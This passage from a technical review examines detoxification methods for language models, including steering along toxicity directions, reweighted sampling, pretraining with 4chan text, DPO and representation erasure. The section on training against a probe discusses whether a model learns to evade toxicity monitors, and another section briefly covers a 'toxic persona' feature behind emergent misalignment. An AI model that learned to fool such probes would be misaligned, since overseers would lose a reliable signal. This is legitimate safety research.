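hₖ = a + (k / (N + 1)) (u·(b − a)) u, for k = 1, …, N

For example, suppose u = (1, 0), a = (5, 3), b = (1, 7) and N = 3. The projected difference is −4, so the points are (4, 3), (3, 3) and (2, 3). Training treats each point in the sequence from a to b as less toxic than the next. With N = 7, the value used in the main experiments, one labelled pair becomes eight pairs.

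Xiao and colleagues describe these points as transitions between non-toxic and toxic text, but the points cover only the part of the difference that lies along u. In the example, the second number stays at 3 until the final step, when it jumps to 7, so seven of the eight training pairs differ only along u. The method assumes, based on the linear representation hypothesis, that the intermediate points correspond to mildly toxic text, but nobody has checked this.

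The reward model is a two-layer network that reads a final-layer representation h and outputs a number r(h). A response's total reward R is the sum over its tokens. Training minimises

−ln σ(0.05 (R₊ − R₋))

where R₊ and R₋ are the totals for the less toxic and more toxic member of a pair, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). If the totals differ by 20, for instance, the model assigns the correct order a probability of σ(1), or 73%. The labels apply to whole responses, so the network learns a score for each token without ever seeing a toxicity label for one.

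### One push, with numbers

While the model generates text, ARGRE compares each token's reward with r̄, the average reward of tokens in the non-toxic training responses. If the token falls short, ARGRE pushes it in proportion to the shortfall:

h′ = h + (1/β) max(0, r̄ − r(h)) u

Suppose r̄ is 1.0, the token's reward is 0.4 and β is 1, as in the experiments. The push is then 0.6 along u. If u is (0.6, 0.8) and the token is at (1, 2), it moves to (1.36, 2.48), and its projection onto u rises from 2.2 to 2.8. A token with a reward of −1.0 would get a push of 2.0, and one with a reward of 1.2 would get none.

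A push of 0.6 does not necessarily raise the reward by 0.6, because distance and reward have different units. If the reward rises by 0.5 for each unit travelled along u, the token ends up at about 0.7, still short of the average. ARGRE then takes five gradient steps:

h ← h + 0.5 ∇r(h)

The gradient ∇r(h) points in the direction that raises the reward fastest from h, and this direction may differ from u. The formula has no threshold, so it also moves tokens whose reward was already above average.

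ARGRE edits the representation after the last layer. Like any push at that point, its directional step favours and penalises the same words in every sentence. The reward model controls only how strongly it does so.

### ARGRE's results on eight models

Xiao and colleagues had eight models continue the challenge prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives average Detoxify scores on a scale from 0 to 100 and the perplexity that the unedited model assigns to the continuations. SFT marks a fine-tuned version.

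| Model | Toxicity, unedited | Directional step only | Full ARGRE | Perplexity, unedited → full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | 48.00 | 19.79 | 18.45 | 9.00 → 12.81 |
| OPT 6.7B | 45.49 | 6.03 | 5.75 | 8.57 → 17.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.79 | 19.40 | 18.30 | 7.14 → 13.24 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 34.80 | 16.53 | 14.43 | 7.44 → 12.66 |
| LLaMA-7B | 43.27 | 19.49 | 18.06 | 6.97 → 12.36 |
| LLaMA-7B-SFT | 46.50 | 19.86 | 19.21 | 6.49 → 12.61 |
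| LLaMA-13B | 41.57 | 18.09 | 17.29 | 6.75 → 11.97 |
| LLaMA-30B | 41.72 | 18.47 | 17.68 | 6.40 → 11.41 |

The paper describes the reduction as "up to 62.21%", but that figure is the average over the eight models. The directional step alone averages 59.63%. The reduction is 87% for OPT and between 57% and 62% for the other seven models. OPT's perplexity also rose the most, so its larger reduction may be due to a stronger push.

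Perplexity rose by 5.67 on average, or roughly 77%. Some of this increase is probably unavoidable, because the original model assigns lower probability to a civil continuation of a rude prompt than to a rude one, even when the civil one is well written. On Wikipedia text, LLaMA-7B's perplexity rose only from 7.14 to 7.57, which is consistent with the method pushing harmless tokens less. Average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks hardly changed.

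ProFS, the weight-editing method, raised the perplexity of the output by 5.70, almost the same amount as ARGRE, but cut toxicity by only 27.88%. GenARM, which uses a separately trained reward model to adjust word probabilities, cut toxicity by 42.98% and raised perplexity by 8.53. These comparisons favour ARGRE, though its training pairs and its scorer both derive from Jigsaw's labels.

ARGRE is also fast. LLaMA-30B took 8.14 seconds to generate 128 tokens without editing, 8.20 with the directional step and 9.30 with the full method. GenARM took 18.94 seconds, and Re-Control, which makes about 200 gradient updates per edit, took 58.69.

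The same method works for other behaviours. Trained on 128 pairs of benign and harmful requests, it raised the share of jailbreak prompts that Mistral 7B refused from 45.1% to 73.0%. This required a new direction and a new reward model, so the result is not evidence that refusal and toxicity share a direction.

### What ARGRE's ablations show

Xiao and colleagues varied parts of the method on LLaMA-7B.

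| Version | Toxicity |
|---|---|
| Unedited model | 43.27 |
| Full ARGRE | 18.06 |
| No gradient steps | 19.49 |
| Gradient steps twice as large | 17.58 |
| 15 interpolated points instead of 7 | 17.8 |
| No interpolation | 26.6 |
| 100 annotated pairs instead of 2,000 | 22.19 |

The gradient steps contribute little, since ARGRE keeps 94% of its effect on LLaMA-7B without them. That remaining effect depends on the reward model as well as the direction, because the reward model helps set the size of each push in the directional step.

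Interpolation matters more, as about a third of the total reduction disappears without it. The direction therefore seems to help in training as well as in steering. But interpolation also gives the reward model eight times as many training pairs, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Interpolating along a random direction would show whether u itself matters. The design is also somewhat circular, because training on points along u makes the reward model give higher rewards for moving along u, and steering then moves tokens along u to raise the reward.

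The result with 100 pairs is better than GenARM's 23.86 with 2,000 pairs. A few examples may be enough to find a principal component when the pairs differ mainly in one way, such as the presence of swear words.

The ARGRE experiments don't test a constant push along u with the same average size, or the same reward model combined with a difference-of-means direction, so they can't show how much of ARGRE's effect comes from its direction and how much from its timing. Eshraghi and colleagues' results suggest that timing matters a lot for fluency.

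Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they use only the first principal component and plan to try more varied directions, which might capture subtler kinds of toxicity. Their models are also old: GPT-2 dates from 2019, OPT from 2022, and LLaMA and Mistral from 2023. Fereidouni and colleagues found that varying the push by token also helps in newer models, and that deciding the push separately for each dimension of the representation further improves the trade-off between toxicity and perplexity. They did not test ARGRE's direction or its reward model.

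### SASA: scoring each candidate word

*Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes SASA (Self-disciplined Autoregressive Sampling), which uses a direction to measure where each possible next token would take the text, then lowers the probability of tokens that lead towards toxicity. It does this without pushing the model's representations.

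The vector w is the direction of the best linear classifier from the worked example, computed from the last-token representations of comments in the Civil Comments collection. Ko and colleagues counted a comment as non-toxic only if its toxicity score was exactly 0, so the toxic class of 597,754 comments includes many that only a few annotators objected to.

At each step, SASA works as follows.

1. It takes the words that the model considers likely and computes the representation h(x) that the text would have with each word x added.
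2. It calculates each word's margin, which is its signed distance from the boundary between the classes: m(x) = w·(h(x) − c)/|w|, where c is the midpoint of the toxic and non-toxic averages. A negative margin means the toxic side.
3. It converts the margins into shares that sum to 1: s(x) = e^m(x) / Σ e^m(y), where the sum runs over all candidate words y.
4. It multiplies each word's original probability p₀(x) by e^(βs(x)) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

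Suppose that a text ends with "I wish you" and there are only three candidates. With β = 3, the probabilities change like this:

| Next word | Margin | Original probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "well" | 1 | 20% | 54% |
| "would" | 0 | 50% | 35% |
| "die" | −2 | 30% | 11% |

In Ko and colleagues' example, an angry prompt ends with the same three words, and SASA cuts the probability of "die" from 0.03 to 0.003.

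They prove that this rule is the best compromise between two goals. Among all probability distributions p over the candidates, it maximises

Σ p(x)s(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/p₀(x))

The first sum rewards words with high margins, and the second penalises departures from the model's original probabilities. The proof takes the margins as given, so it guarantees less toxic text only if the classifier ranks the candidates correctly.

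SASA changes word probabilities even when the text is harmless. For example, 20 harmless candidates might have shares ranging from 0.045 to 0.055. At β = 500, the highest setting in the experiments, SASA would raise the probability of the word with the largest share by a factor of e⁵ (about 148) relative to the word with the smallest, although their margins differ by only 0.2. This may explain why perplexity rises even on non-toxic prompts.

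The table gives results at β = 500. Maximum toxicity is measured the same way as for DESTEIN, and perplexity is measured with a larger model from the same family.

| Model | Prompts | Maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Non-toxic | 0.327 → 0.083 | 6.6 → 12.1 |
| GPT-2 Large | Challenge | 0.883 → 0.267 | 6.9 → 15.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Non-toxic | 0.323 → 0.101 | 5.1 → 7.6 |
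| Llama 2 7B | Challenge | 0.870 → 0.426 | 5.3 → 7.2 |

The strongest competitor was RAD (reward-augmented decoding), which uses the same reweighting formula but takes its scores from a separate reward model. On the challenge prompts, RAD lowered Llama 2's toxicity to 0.481 at a perplexity similar to SASA's. With GPT-2 Large, it lowered toxicity only to 0.383, but its perplexity of 10.3 was much lower than SASA's. The language model's own representations thus worked about as well as a separate reward model. SASA was also faster, taking 3.1 hours to generate with Llama 2, compared with 5.6 for RAD and 2.9 without detoxification.

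SASA worked better on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, where maximum toxicity on the challenge prompts fell from 0.727 to 0.234. Ko and colleagues suggest this is because a chat model's representations contain more information about toxicity. A chat model may also have more civil words among its likely candidates, which would give SASA better options.

SASA leaves many swear words in the text. When Ko and colleagues also banned a list of 403 words, maximum toxicity for Llama 2 fell from 0.426 to 0.178, but perplexity rose from 7.2 to 19.7. Their examples of remaining failures include a report of a gang shouting abuse at the police and a singer's apology for having been a "total douchebag". Perspective flagged both, though neither insults the reader, so some of SASA's measured failures are scoring errors.

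### DAPI: choosing among five vectors

DAPI (Domain Adaptive toxicity Probe vector Intervention) replaces the single toxicity vector with several. Cho and colleagues reasoned that one probe trained on Jigsaw's comments would mostly learn insults and obscenity, because threats are rare in that data and only 1,405 comments attack someone's identity.

Insults, identity hate, obscenity and threats each have their own probe vector, and a fifth is trained for the 5,707 toxic comments that fit none of these categories. To keep the vectors distinct, training also penalises the sum of the absolute cosines between them. This lowered the average cosine from about 0.36 to 0.25, although the cosine between the insult and obscenity vectors was still 0.71.

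At each step, DAPI averages the representations of all tokens so far, taken just before the last layer's MLP, and picks the vector wᵢ with the highest cosine to that average. If even the highest cosine is negative, it does nothing. Otherwise, it subtracts the vector from the latest token's final representation:

h′ = h − αwᵢ

DAPI sets α by making a trial subtraction and measuring how much the next-word probabilities change. The average α was 16.8, close to the fixed value of 17 that Cho and colleagues used for comparison.

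On the challenge prompts, DAPI cut GPT-2 Large's average Perspective score from 0.415 to 0.089, compared with 0.224 for a single probe vector. In GPT-2 XL, it cut the score from 0.483 to 0.103, compared with 0.335 for the single vector. GPT-2 Large's perplexity on Wikipedia barely changed, from 18.77 to 18.78, but this is weak evidence of how fluent detoxified text is, because DAPI probably makes few changes to Wikipedia text. A comparison by four language-processing experts is better evidence. Across continuations of 100 prompts, they judged DAPI's output less toxic than every other method's and about as natural as unsteered GPT-2's.

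Cho and colleagues also grouped the prompts by their main kind of toxicity. For this test, they used the five vectors with a fixed α.

| Kind of prompt | Unsteered | One vector | Five vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 0.455 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Insult | 0.378 | 0.202 | 0.108 |
| Threat | 0.534 | 0.313 | 0.148 |
| Identity hate | 0.465 | 0.315 | 0.139 |

The single vector reduced identity hate by 32% and threats by 41%, less than the 47% to 48% reductions for the more common kinds of toxicity. Cho and colleagues overstate this difference by calling it a failure, but using five vectors did bring the largest gains on threats and identity hate.

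In the ablations, fixing α raised toxicity from 0.089 to 0.140, and also dropping the penalty on similar vectors made almost no further difference. But when Cho and colleagues also removed the vector for uncategorised comments, leaving only the four named categories, toxicity rose to 0.274, worse than with a single probe. Much of DAPI's advantage therefore depends on a vector for toxicity that Jigsaw's labels don't describe.

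It was also important that DAPI subtracted nothing when all the cosines were negative. When it subtracted a vector anyway, Wikipedia perplexity rose to 21.9 and toxicity rose from 0.089 to 0.145, so unnecessary pushes can apparently make text more toxic as well as less fluent.

This approach risks suppressing harmless words. The words that the identity hate vector promotes most include "homosexuals", "gays", "lesbians" and "LGBT", which are names for groups and not slurs, so subtracting the vector discourages the model from mentioning gay people at all. Perspective would probably score the resulting text as less toxic, because it tends to score such mentions as toxic. On FairPrism, a separate dataset about harms to social groups, DAPI lowered toxicity by only 37%, from 0.230 to 0.146, though the single vector lowered it less, to 0.183.

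### What each method assumes about the direction

| Method | Direction | How the method uses it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGRE | First principal component of paired differences | Adds it in proportion to the reward shortfall | One axis reduces toxicity of every kind |
| SASA | Best linear classifier | Scores the text with each candidate word added | The classifier ranks continuations correctly |
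| DAPI | Five probe vectors | Subtracts the one most similar to the text so far | Toxicity comes in kinds that the context reveals |

SASA makes the weakest assumption, because it uses a classifier's direction only to detect toxicity. In the worked example, the best classifier's direction was good for detection but poor to push along. DAPI pushes along probe vectors, which may work because its push is at the last layer and mostly penalises offensive words.

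For a given shortfall, ARGRE's directional step also changes a word's score by the same amount whatever text comes before it, so "die" is affected equally after "I wish you" and after "in winter the flowers". SASA can treat the two cases differently because it scores the whole text, including the new word. Whether it does so correctly depends on its classifier, which was trained on whole comments but has to score unfinished sentences.

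The results also conflict on whether rare kinds of toxicity need their own vectors. SASA uses only one direction, yet on the challenge prompts it reduced Llama 2's rate of threats by 92% and identity attacks by 93%, more than insults (76%) or profanity (59%). Cho and colleagues found the reverse with a single probe. The difference may come from the training data, since Civil Comments is far larger than Jigsaw's Wikipedia set. It may also be partly due to measurement, because threats and identity attacks were much rarer in Llama 2's output to begin with, and scores just above the threshold need only a small change to fall below it.

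## Experiments on training: what creates, moves or removes the direction

Steering a trained model shows whether pushing along a direction changes its output, but not where the direction came from or whether training could remove it. Researchers have studied these questions by training models on different amounts of toxic text, or training them to avoid toxicity in different ways, and comparing the results. Adding posts from a toxic forum to a small model's training data made the model easier to steer away from toxicity. Training that made models less toxic mostly left their representations of toxic and non-toxic text easy to separate, though after one training method, pushing along the direction had the opposite effect.

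### Adding toxic text to the training data

Developers often filter toxic text out of pretraining data to stop the model from imitating it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that this filtering can make toxicity harder to control later. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If the model rarely sees toxic text, its direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with directions for unrelated concepts, and steering along it would disturb those concepts too.

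They call this overlap entanglement. For a feature i with unit direction vᵢ, it is the largest absolute cosine with any other feature's direction:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ·vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

In a plane, three directions at 0°, 60° and 120° each have an entanglement of 0.5. Moving the second and third to 80° and 100° lowers the first direction's entanglement to 0.17 but raises theirs to 0.94. One feature can therefore become easier to isolate while others become harder.

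The researchers first tested the idea on a toy transformer whose residual stream had only four dimensions. They trained it on sequences from three simple random processes, which gave it 12 patterns to represent, and varied how much data one process supplied. Patterns from the well-represented processes had an average entanglement of about 0.8. Those from the under-represented process were more entangled, but their entanglement fell towards 0.8 as the process supplied more data, so extra data made rare features about as easy to isolate as common ones, but no easier.

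They then pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, from scratch. Each version was trained on the same roughly 20 billion tokens from C4, a collection of filtered web text, with posts from the forum 4chan added in proportions from 0% to 25%, in steps of five percentage points. They trained each mixture twice with different random seeds.

The researchers trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head in the 0% and 25% models, at the last token of ToxiGen statements, using human labels. Average accuracy on held-out statements was only about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher in the 25% model, which was trained on 4chan data. More of its heads also reached high accuracy, which matters because the researchers later steered only 30 heads.

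They also trained probes on the residual stream, using Jigsaw's comments, and looked up the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's best probe. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model. The 4chan model's list includes "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jews", so the probe may partly reflect which groups 4chan posters attack.

These results support the theory less than the researchers suggest. The researchers didn't measure entanglement in Olmo-1B, and higher probe accuracy doesn't establish it, because a direction can separate two classes well and still overlap with directions for other concepts. The 25% model was also trained on over a quarter more text than the C4-only model. Training a model on C4 plus the same amount of harmless forum text would show whether the probes improved because the added posts were toxic or because the training text was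 larger and more varied.

### Steering models that had seen 4chan

Li and colleagues steered the models by adding fixed vectors to the outputs of 30 attention heads. The table gives average Perspective scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for continuations of 3,000 prompts from each dataset. The last column gives perplexity on ordinary web text, calculated from the loss they report.

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity |
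|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 13.5 |
| | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 13.9 |
| | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 15.2 |
| | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 17.8 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 13.7 |
| | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 14.2 |
| | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 25.3 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the other model before steering but less toxic with weak steering, at almost the same perplexity.

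The advantage depends on the prompts. With medium steering, the 4chan model had about the same perplexity as the clean model with strong steering. At these settings, the 4chan model was less than half as toxic as the clean model on ToxiGen, but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. The researchers had used ToxiGen to find which heads represent toxicity, so their steering may suit that dataset better.

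Strong steering raised perplexity by 84% in the 4chan model and by 32% in the clean one. This is also evidence against the idea that the toxic direction had become less entangled, because steering along a less entangled direction should disturb other concepts less. However, steering may have moved representations further in the 4chan model if its toxic and non-toxic representations were further apart, which could explain the larger increase.

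On ToxiGen, toxicity after steering was lowest for the model trained with 10% 4chan data. It rose at higher percentages but stayed below the clean model's.

A prompt asking for respectful output also worked better on the 4chan model, cutting its RealToxicityPrompts score from 46.1 to 24.8 while hardly changing the clean model's. Perhaps the model had learned 4chan's style as a distinct way of writing, which either a prompt or steering can suppress. If so, the direction might represent the forum's style as much as toxicity. But probes also worked better on the 4chan model when tested on ToxiGen, whose text GPT-3 wrote, which suggests that the direction doesn't represent only that style.

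The evidence comes from one small model design, one clean source and one toxic source. C4 has already been filtered, so unfiltered web text might contain enough toxicity to provide most of the benefit. The best proportion of toxic data for a model trained on trillions of tokens could be far from 10%, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find it by experiment.

### Preference training and small shifts across many neurons

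Companies usually reduce toxicity after pretraining, and one common method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, by minimising

−ln σ(β(r₊ − r₋)), where r = ln(p(y) / p₀(y))

Here p(y) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a continuation y, and p₀(y) is the probability that the original model assigns to it. The values r₊ and r₋ are for the preferred and rejected continuations, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how strongly the model responds to the difference. The formula contains only the probabilities of texts, so it does not specify what changes inside the model.

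DPO worked better on models trained on 4chan posts. Li and colleagues report that after DPO, the clean model scored 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts and the 10% model scored 13.0. The 4chan posts helped supervised fine-tuning on instruction data much less, with scores of 28.0 and 25.8.

Lee and colleagues found that GPT-2's toxic value vectors survive DPO almost unchanged, and they concluded that the model learns to activate them less. Yang and colleagues tested how much of the drop in toxicity this lower activation explains. They applied DPO to four models, then, in each original model, set the activations of the 256 neurons most aligned with a toxicity probe to their average values after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

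Much of the remaining effect comes from small shifts in activation throughout the MLPs. Yang and colleagues measured each neuron's contribution to toxicity by multiplying its activation by the projection of its value vector onto the toxic direction. After DPO, this contribution fell in 52% to 58% of neurons and rose in the others.

A neuron with an anti-toxic value vector contributes to toxicity when its activation is negative. For example, if the vector's projection onto the toxic direction is −0.5 and the activation is −0.1, the neuron contributes (−0.1) × (−0.5) = 0.05 towards toxicity. If DPO moves the activation to −0.06, the contribution falls to 0.03. The table covers the neurons whose contribution fell, divided into four groups.

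| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Change in activation | Share in GPT-2 Medium | Share in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Toxic | Negative | Becomes more negative | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Anti-toxic | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Anti-toxic | Negative | Becomes less negative | 50.9% | 25.5% |

Setting all four groups of neurons to their values after DPO achieved 85% to 121% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. But this doesn't show that DPO works through four special groups, because together they include every neuron whose contribution fell. Leaving out the neurons whose contribution rose was bound to exaggerate the effect. Even random shifts would produce four such groups, and Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between a neuron's shift and its alignment with the probe.

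The neurons whose contribution rose provide more convincing evidence. Setting only those neurons to their values after DPO made all four models more toxic. The probe's direction therefore predicts whether a large set of tiny changes will make the output more or less toxic, though it predicts little about how DPO will change any particular neuron.

Yang and colleagues used this finding to reduce toxicity without training. Their method changes the activations of 55% of neurons by 1%, in whichever direction lowers each neuron's contribution to toxicity. The table compares Detoxify scores on the challenge prompts.

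| Model | Original | Probe steering | DPO | Activation editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.310 | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.335 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 0.216 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.350 | 0.191 | 0.125 |

Subtracting the probe's vector at the last layer achieved between 50% and 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Activation editing matched or beat DPO in every model. In Llama, it left perplexity on Wikipedia text almost unchanged at 7.1, whereas DPO and probe steering roughly doubled it. In all four models, though, continuations overlapped less with the real text after activation editing than after DPO.

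Changing activations by 5% in 50% of neurons reduced toxicity less than changing them by 1% in 55% of neurons, although the 5% changes should add up to a much larger shift along the toxic direction. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' explanation, so the method may work partly for some other reason.

DPO probably doesn't make chosen and rejected text harder to tell apart in general. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compares Qwen3-0.6B before and after preference training on general-purpose answers. At most layers, probes separated chosen from rejected answers slightly better after training.

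Training can also make a model behave worse by moving it along a direction it already has. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder feature, called a "toxic persona", that represents a kind of character rather than rude wording. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice makes this feature more active. Artificially activating it in the original model made the model better at predicting the incorrect advice, which helps explain why training on that advice strengthens the feature.

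### Training against a probe

Developers could train a model to lower its score on a toxicity probe, but the model might learn to evade the probe and remain just as toxic. Wehner and Fritz tested this on Gemma-3-1B with three sets of probes. They used some probes in training, held others back, and trained new ones on the model's representations after training. The new probes should still work if the model had only learned to evade the training probes, but should do no better than guessing if training had removed all linear information about toxicity.

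They used the probes in two ways. For DPO, they had the model write five responses to each of 10,000 toxic comments and took the responses with the lowest and highest probe scores as the preferred and rejected texts. For comparison, they also chose pairs with an ordinary toxicity classifier. In separate experiments, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's output to the loss as a penalty:

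loss = prediction loss + λ P(toxic | h)

where h is the average representation of the training text at layer 20 and λ is the strength of the penalty. The original model gave toxic responses to 22% or 23% of test comments.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-back probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs chosen by classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
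| DPO, pairs chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one-probe penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten-probe penalty | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Training with probes did not remove the linear information about toxicity, since new probes still had an AUROC of at least 0.926 in all four cases. The one-probe penalty experiment shows slight signs of evasion, because the training probe did worse than without a penalty but a new probe did better. The penalty also had little effect on behaviour. Fine-tuning without it raised toxicity by 16 percentage points, and the penalty prevented only three of those.

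Wehner and Fritz were surprised that DPO preserved the probes' accuracy better when probes chose the pairs. They suggest that this version gives the model an incentive to keep the features the probes detect. This seems doubtful because the DPO loss is the same whatever chooses the pairs, and the model never receives the probe's score. This could also explain why DPO produced so little evasion. Training with the penalty directly adjusts the representations to lower the probe's output, while DPO adjusts only the probabilities of texts.

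The AUROC of 0.770 after classifier-based DPO may be low because training removed some of the information. Another possible reason is that the probes were tested on the trained model's own responses, and training may have eliminated the most blatantly toxic ones, leaving subtler cases that are harder to classify. Chance could also explain much of the difference. Wehner and Fritz measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so an 11% rate means 11 toxic responses. If they used the same responses for the AUROC, its margin of error would be roughly ±0.17. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether probe-based DPO removes toxic processing or only its expression in the output.

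### A penalty that reversed the direction

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, intervene during pretraining. Their method keeps toxic passages in the training data but trains the model not to predict them. To find the relevant tokens, it estimates how much learning to predict each token t would promote toxic output:

S(t) = (g₁ − g₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(t)

Here g₁ and g₀ are the average gradients of the log-probability of toxic and non-toxic completions with respect to the model's parameters, and g(t) is the corresponding gradient for the training token. H describes the curvature of the training loss with respect to the parameters. g₁ − g₀ is again a difference of means, computed from gradients instead of representations.

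IF-GUIDE selects up to 2% of the training tokens and trains the model to lower their probability, while training on the rest as usual. In Pythia-1B, this cut average maximum toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.585 to 0.118 but raised perplexity from 18.7 to 22.2. Removing toxic documents from the training data cut toxicity only to 0.375. When toxicity was measured with a classifier designed for implicit toxicity, IF-GUIDE produced a smaller drop, from 0.548 to 0.245, so the method probably works best on overtly offensive language.

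To see how the IF-GUIDE version of Pythia-1B avoids toxicity, Coalson and colleagues computed a toxic direction for it and another for the ordinary Pythia-1B. Each direction was the difference between the mean last-layer representations of 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic prompts. They then added each direction, multiplied by a factor between −5 and 5, while the corresponding model generated text.

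In the ordinary model, increasing the steering strength along the toxic direction from −5 to 5 steadily raised toxicity from 0.47 to 0.69. In the IF-GUIDE model, adding the direction had no effect, and subtracting it raised toxicity to 1.0. Coalson and colleagues conclude that the direction had come to suppress toxic output in the IF-GUIDE model.

The reversal makes sense if a model trained with IF-GUIDE learns to suppress offensive words, most strongly after toxic prompts. An ordinary model becomes more likely to write something toxic after such a prompt, so its average representation of toxic prompts contains a component that makes offensive words more likely. In the IF-GUIDE model, the difference between toxic and non-toxic prompts would instead contain a component that makes those words less likely, and subtracting it would make them more likely.

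EleutherAI's guarantee for the difference of means doesn't cover this case, because the labels describe the prompt, and the IF-GUIDE model may be least likely to write offensive words when the prompt is most toxic.

However, subtracting the direction may have produced the score of 1.0 simply by breaking the text. When Coalson and colleagues made the penalty too strong in another experiment, the model repeated tokens endlessly and its toxicity score exceeded 0.80. The two directions may also differ in length, so five times one may be a larger shift than five times the other.

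A second test used 426 prompts that led the ordinary model to predict an offensive word, and converted the residual stream at every layer into probabilities over the vocabulary. In both the ordinary model and a version trained with DPO, the probability of offensive words began to rise around layer 10. DPO changed this probability only in the last three layers, lowering it from 0.16 to 0.13 at the final layer. In the IF-GUIDE model, it never exceeded 0.004.

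This result shows only that the model's layers don't promote offensive words, but Coalson and colleagues take it as evidence that the layers contain no toxic representations. The model could still detect toxic text without tending to continue it, and the reversed direction suggests that it does. Training a probe on its representations would settle whether it detects toxic text.

### Making toxic and non-toxic text indistinguishable

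REPO, a method presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, is designed to remove the difference itself. In the abstract of the conference version, *REPO*, the researchers argue that DPO and similar methods leave harmful directions that linear probes can still find. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, describe how it works. They attach a discriminator, a small classifier, to the last layer and train it to tell whether each token's representation comes from a toxic or a non-toxic continuation. At the same time, they train the language model to make the discriminator fail. The language model minimises

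αK − (1 − α)D

where D is the discriminator's error and K measures how far the model's next-word probabilities on non-toxic text have moved from the original model's. The constant α balances the two goals. Without K, the model could fool the discriminator by making all its representations the same.

The reasoning is that if a toxic continuation produced the same last-layer representation as a civil one, the model would choose its next word as if the text so far had been civil.

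Training with REPO on Lee and colleagues' pairs lowered average Perspective scores on the challenge prompts from 0.513 to 0.206 in GPT-2 Medium and from 0.486 to 0.215 in Gemma 2B. DPO lowered them to 0.224 and 0.244, so REPO was only slightly better on this test. Its advantage was generally larger when the researchers tried to bring the toxicity back with adversarial prompts or further fine-tuning.

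A comparison of two discriminators in GPT-2 Small gives some evidence on whether toxicity is linear. A linear discriminator cut toxicity from 0.512 to 0.240, and one with an extra layer cut it to 0.191, so the linear one achieved 85% of the larger reduction. More than one direction may have been involved, because the discriminator keeps learning and can find a new direction whenever the model removes an old one.

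Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues found that REPO changed activations more in the neurons most strongly aligned with or against a toxicity probe than in other neurons. DPO did the same to a lesser degree. The study measured only the size of the change, so its result is compatible with that of Yang and colleagues, who measured whether activations rose or fell and found almost no correlation.

These results do not establish that the toxic direction is gone. The REPO paper does not report training a new probe on the edited model, which is the test Wehner and Fritz used. A new probe could find differences between toxic and non-toxic text that the discriminator used in training no longer detects. That discriminator was also applied only to the last layer, and REPO's changes are concentrated in the later layers, so earlier layers may separate toxic from non-toxic text as well as before.

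Indirect evidence suggests that part of REPO's effect can lie along a single direction in each layer. The researchers estimated this direction by subtracting the original model's average representation of toxic text from the edited model's, then removed it while the edited model generated text. Some of the toxicity returned in GPT-2 Medium, but hardly any in Gemma 2B.

Removing the direction completely might also leave a model unable to recognise abuse, as Singh and colleagues warned. REPO left Gemma's accuracy on MMLU unchanged, but MMLU doesn't test whether a model can recognise toxicity.

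### Separating detection from behaviour

Training several versions of the same model can show whether the toxicity of its output depends on how easily toxic text can be detected in its representations, which a single finished model can't show. In Wehner and Fritz's experiments, new probes had an AUROC of 0.992 in a model that gave toxic responses to 15% of comments and 0.958 in one that did so for 38%. Linear separation can therefore be good in models that behave very differently. Similarly, in Atil and colleagues' unlearning experiment, Olmo3-7B's output became less toxic while representations in its late layers became more aligned with the toxicity probes.

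Comparing versions of a model trained on different data also helps to identify causes. Li and colleagues held the clean text constant and varied the amount of 4chan text, so they could attribute the change in steering to the added posts, though not specifically to their toxicity. Causes are harder to tell apart in the Olmo 3 study, which followed a direction through the checkpoints of one training run, because the amount of data, the kind of data and the model's general ability all changed together.

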